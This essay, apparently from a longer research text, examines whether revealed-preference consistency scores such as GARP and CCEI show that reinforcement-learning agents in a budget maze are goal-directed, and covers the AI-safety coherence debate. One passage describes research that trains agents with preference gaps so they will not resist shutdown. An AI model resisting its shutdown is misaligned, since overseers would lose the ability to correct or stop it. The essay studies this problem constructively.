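The agent that collects only crosses does worst in the last two columns because they compare returns. It ranks first on the random-reward ratio because its choices are optimal for 37.5 per cent of the random rewards, but only 4 per cent of random policies would make those choices. The agent with the highest return gets a ratio of zero because no fixed rewards for crosses and rings, other than zero for both, fit its choices. It failed the linear test for the same reason.

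MEG agrees with the CCEI here. No increasing utility function makes both of the inconsistent agent's bundles the best on offer. The closest functions leave each bundle tied for best with one other, so they predict it with probability 1/2, compared with 1/5 for random choice, and the agent scores log(1/2) − log(1/5) = 0.92. If β could be negative, this agent would get the maximum score of 1.61, because its choices also fit an agent trying to end up with as little as possible. MEG has a clear advantage over the CCEI on these budgets because it gives zero to an agent that picks bundles at random. Such an agent would pass GARP, and so get a perfect CCEI of 1, 84 per cent of the time.

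That agreement depends on letting MEG use the same utility functions as GARP, and on having several budgets.

| Measure | What the tester needs to know | What it detects | What it misses | How GARP compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo scores for pairs | Which object the agent reached | A ranking that predicts new choices | Trade-offs between quantities, and conflicts among near-ties | Tests quantities, but needs prices or budgets |
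| MEG | The agent's actions, how the environment responds, and a family of utility functions | Actions that a utility function predicts better than chance | Goals outside the family, and the difference between means and ends | Covers every increasing utility function without a search, but needs a separate check of power |
| Random-reward ratio | The states, the transitions and a distribution of rewards | Policies that are optimal for many rewards | Firm but unusual goals | Needs no distribution of rewards |
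| Rational value risk | The designer's reward and the true value of each action | Lost return | Consistent pursuit of anything else | Ignores the designer's reward |
| Capability-adjusted score | The assigned goal and the agent's ability at each part of the task | Ability the agent doesn't use | Goals that nobody assigned | Needs no assigned goal, but can mistake clumsiness for inconsistency |

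## Does a high consistency score show that an agent is goal-directed?

The argument from a high score to a goal has three steps.

1. The agent's choices satisfy GARP.
2. Some utility function therefore rationalises them.
3. The agent therefore pursues whatever that function ranks highly.

A tester can check directly whether an agent's choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If they do, Afriat's theorem shows that some increasing utility function fits every choice. If the CCEI is 0.95, the choices satisfy GARP only approximately, and no increasing utility function fits all of them. Any stronger conclusion, such as that the agent is goal-directed, needs new evidence.

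The third step doesn't follow from any theorem. Many functions may fit the same choices, and a good fit doesn't show what produced them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes this point about reward functions. Behaviour results from a reward and a planning algorithm together, so nobody can infer the reward without assuming something about the algorithm, and watching the agent in many tasks doesn't necessarily help. An agent that maximises a reward acts the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward, or one that has no reward and follows a fixed rule that produces the same actions.

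### A rule that always passes

Suppose an agent always spends half its budget on each of two goods. If its budget is w and it spends s on the first good, it gets s/p₁ of the first and (w − s)/p₂ of the second. The product of the two quantities is

s(w − s) ÷ (p₁p₂)

The prices only divide the product by a constant, so the best s is always w/2. The half-and-half rule therefore maximises the product at any prices, and its CCEI is 1 on any set of budgets. Similarly, spending any fixed share α on the first good maximises x^α × y^(1−α), where x and y are the quantities.

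In the budget maze, an agent could follow this rule just by watching the step counter. It walks left until it has used half its steps, then walks right. With 8 steps, it collects (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) without comparing bundles. The worm's steering reflex is another example, at least with two goods.

A behaviourist could reply that this walker does maximise the product, because that is what its choices reveal. The two descriptions make the same predictions on ordinary budgets but different ones in other situations, which a tester can create.

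An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes could also pass. Amin and Singh note that an agent whose reward is zero everywhere can behave in any way, including exactly as if it had some other reward. Power calculations can't rule this out, because they only measure how often random choosers fail.

### Why every policy fits some reward

More generally, every policy is optimal for some reward function, which seems to make testing for consistency pointless. For any policy, we can assign a reward of 0 to each action that the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 to every other action. The policy's return is then 0, and no policy can get a higher return.

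Every policy is optimal for some reward over states and actions, even one that makes a robot twitch at random. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) adds that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes it the only optimal policy.

GARP avoids this problem because the tester fixes the goods in advance. A reward over states and actions can fit even the inconsistent maze agent's choices, because it can value the same bundle differently in each maze. An increasing utility function can't fit those choices because it gives each bundle the same value in every maze. GARP loses this advantage if the tester keeps redefining the goods until the agent passes.

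### Goals without consistent choices

A low score also doesn't always mean that an agent lacks a goal. The agent may have a goal but incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make them choose it. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

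A maze agent could work like a committee of two, with one member wanting crosses and the other wanting rings. It would prefer one bundle to another only if neither member objected. At prices (2, 1) it might take (3, 2), and at prices (1, 2) it might take (2, 3). Neither choice is a mistake by the agent's own standards, because each time it could have got more of one object only by giving up some of the other. But these are the same choices the inconsistent agent made, so its CCEI is 0.875.

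The usual argument against such preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the agent holds A, which it prefers to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off. According to the post, the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A− and keep B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades it will face, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

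The same policy would prevent the GARP violation in the two mazes. The agent turned down (2, 4) when it took (3, 2) in the first maze, so it would not take (2, 3) in the second. However, the agent has to remember what it turned down, and the tester resets its memory between budgets. The reset is a sensible control for other reasons, but it makes an agent with this policy look inconsistent. A tester who suspects incomplete preferences could also run the budgets in sequence without resetting the memory.

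Relaxing GARP to allow for gaps is a poor solution because every agent that spends all its steps would pass. The committee could accept any bundle that uses the whole budget. Copying the test with the extra dollar would be better. The tester finds two bundles that the agent chooses about equally often and adds one ring to the first. If the agent was indifferent, it should now favour the first bundle about as strongly as it favours six rings over five. If the extra ring makes much less difference, the agent probably has a gap.

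Some researchers deliberately train agents to have gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who wanted agents that would not resist being shut down. They used a special reward to train deep reinforcement learning agents in small grid environments to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between long and short episodes, and still scored close to the maximum for usefulness. A tester who counted only the objects collected could think that such an agent wasted most of its budget whenever it picked a short episode.

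*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown and otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. If engineers build agents this way, goal-directed agents with incomplete preferences could become common.

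An agent whose goals change can score even lower. Suppose an agent wants only crosses when a lamp in the maze is on, and only rings when the lamp is off. If the lamp is on at prices (2, 1) and off at prices (1, 2), the agent takes (4, 0) and then (0, 4). Its CCEI is only 0.5, although it pursues a single goal at any moment. Computing a separate CCEI for each state of the lamp would give two perfect scores. Andrews similarly recommends giving a language model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch.

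If the tester doesn't know what triggers the change, a program could look for the smallest number of groups the choices can be split into so that each group satisfies GARP. As with the CCEI, this number needs to be compared with the result for random choosers, because any set of choices passes if each choice gets its own group.

A consistency score also doesn't show how many goals are behind an agent's choices, because several sub-agents can share one body. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car moves, although both people in the second have definite goals. If that couple settled on a stable compromise, such as maximising the sum of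 the square roots of hours on the mountain and hours in the sea, their choices would pass GARP as if one person had made them.

### The argument over coherence

A related debate in AI safety concerns coherence arguments. These start from cases like the stamp collector who pays for a series of trades that lead back to the original stamp. Their conclusion is that an agent will waste resources unless it acts as if maximising expected utility. Some people inferred from this that advanced AI systems would be goal-directed, and therefore dangerous if their goals differed from ours.

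Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this last inference fails. As Grace summarises his argument, any behaviour fits some utility function, just as any policy fits some reward. Even a creature that twitches on the ground could be maximising a utility function. An observer also can't show that someone wasted money by flying to Paris and back, since the traveller may have wanted to visit for a while and then come home. Coherence alone therefore can't imply that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

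Grace accepts that no behaviour is logically ruled out, but thinks it matters more how likely each behaviour is. She also argues that an agent can be incoherent even if an observer could find a utility function for everything it does, because coherence depends on the agent's actual internal preferences. Her example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. An observer could say the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, but if it really just wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

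She sees three ways in which incoherence could lead to change:

- The agent may revise its own preferences.
- The people or processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones.
- Coherent agents may win in competition with incoherent ones.

Grace expects agents that become more coherent to stay close to their original preferences. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of swaps. It will also waste less, just as a company makes more progress by sticking to any one plan than by cycling through three chief executives with different plans. Greater coherence would therefore usually make behaviour more goal-directed.

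She is cautious about how strong this pressure is, noting that it has not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments may not apply at all to a creature that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways and nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts Shah's logical point that coherence doesn't require goal-directedness.

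Shah's objection is correct, but it is weaker against a GARP test than against coherence arguments in general, because the twitching creature's utility doesn't depend on crosses and rings. The half-and-half walker is a more serious problem for testers. The pressure Grace describes can act on a reinforcement learning agent only before the tester freezes its weights. Training may remove wasteful habits that reduce reward, but it puts little pressure on choices that never affect reward.

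Her point about probability is still useful. Suppose half of all trained agents are goal-directed, and 90 per cent of those would pass a given GARP test. A pass is stronger evidence that an agent is goal-directed if fewer of the other half would pass too.

| Share of other agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passes is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 53% |

If most agents without goals chose at random, the first row would describe a test with a demanding set of budgets. If many of them followed simple rules like the walker's, the last row would be closer to the truth, and the tester would learn almost nothing from a perfect score. Nobody has measured how common such rules are among trained agents.

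### Another meaning of coherence

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising reward is not enough for intelligent behaviour and that agents need coherence to complement it. They use "coherence" to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, not consistent preferences.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that when an agent can't currently observe everything it needs to know, it can help to rearrange the world first. Expert Tetris players, for example, rotate a falling piece on the screen instead of imagining it rotated, and a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. These actions earn no reward by themselves, and agents are slow to discover them through ordinary training because the benefit comes much later. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that this behaviour may increase reward, but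 deny that maximising reward is the principle behind it.

They propose representing both the environment's features and the agent's weights as complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. The agent and the environment are coherent when the angles match. If a feature has size |φ|, a weight has size |w| and the angles differ by θ, their product is

|w||φ| × (cos θ + i sin θ)

At θ = 0, the imaginary part is zero and the real part, which represents ordinary value, is at its maximum. The proposal is conceptual and includes no algorithm or experiment, so it is too early to say whether it would improve agents.

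The proposal suggests a way a budget test could go wrong, though it doesn't directly address whether GARP reveals goals. Suppose an agent without memory can push a block to mark that it has already collected a cross. The two steps this takes may be useful, but the tester would record them as waste. The tester should check what an agent did with such steps before concluding that it was careless.

### Evidence that would support the inference

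The same choices can't show whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or following a habit, so the tester needs situations in which the two lead to different choices. The walker is an example of how this could work. In the table, the other agent actually chooses the bundle with the highest product.

| Situation, with 8 steps | Product maximiser | Half-and-half walker |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
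| Prices (1, 1), with ten rings already collected | (8, 10) | (4, 14) |
| Prices (2, 1), but a new wall makes the route to the cross 4 steps long | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |

In the second situation, the maximiser uses every step to collect crosses because it already has plenty of rings, while the walker splits its steps as usual. The tester can detect this difference without knowing that the product matters. Suppose each agent had earlier faced prices (2, 1) with 24 steps and collected (6, 12). If the walker now ends with (4, 14), it has turned down (6, 12), which it could have reached by collecting six crosses and two more rings. But (4, 14) would have taken only 22 of the 24 steps on the earlier occasion. The two choices violate GARP, so the walker loses its perfect consistency score once the tester gives it some rings at the start. The agents should have started some training episodes with objects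 already collected, or the unfamiliar count might confuse an agent that does have a goal.

Blocking a route provides a different kind of evidence. The walker bumps into the new wall until half its steps are gone, then collects four rings. An agent that wants crosses should go round the wall and collect the same bundle as it would with an open corridor of 4 steps, because the detour only increases the number of steps needed to reach a cross. Requiring the same bundle is stricter than requiring the agent to find the cross eventually, and it connects the agent's navigation to its preferences. Before interpreting a failure, the tester should check that the agent can get round a wall when there is only one object to reach.

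Predicting unseen choices is the most general check. In the situation with free rings, any agent with stable preferences that had earlier taken (6, 12) must finish with at least six crosses, whatever its utility function. The tester can write down many such predictions before running new budgets, then count how many are correct. The tester should also predict the same choices with simple rules, such as spending a fixed share of the steps on each type of object, because an agent's goal explains little if such a rule predicts its choices just as well.

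Extreme budgets may be especially informative. A commenter on the forum post *contra strong coherence* distinguishes agents that maximise one simple utility function from agents with habits learned from past rewards and triggered by particular circumstances. The commenter expects the two to behave very differently, especially in extreme situations, and is not sure that the second kind should be called goal-directed, even though people may belong to it. In the maze, the tester could make a cross require ten times as many steps as a ring, or allow hundreds of steps. An agent that still chooses consistently under these budgets is less likely to be relying on habits that only suited its training mazes.
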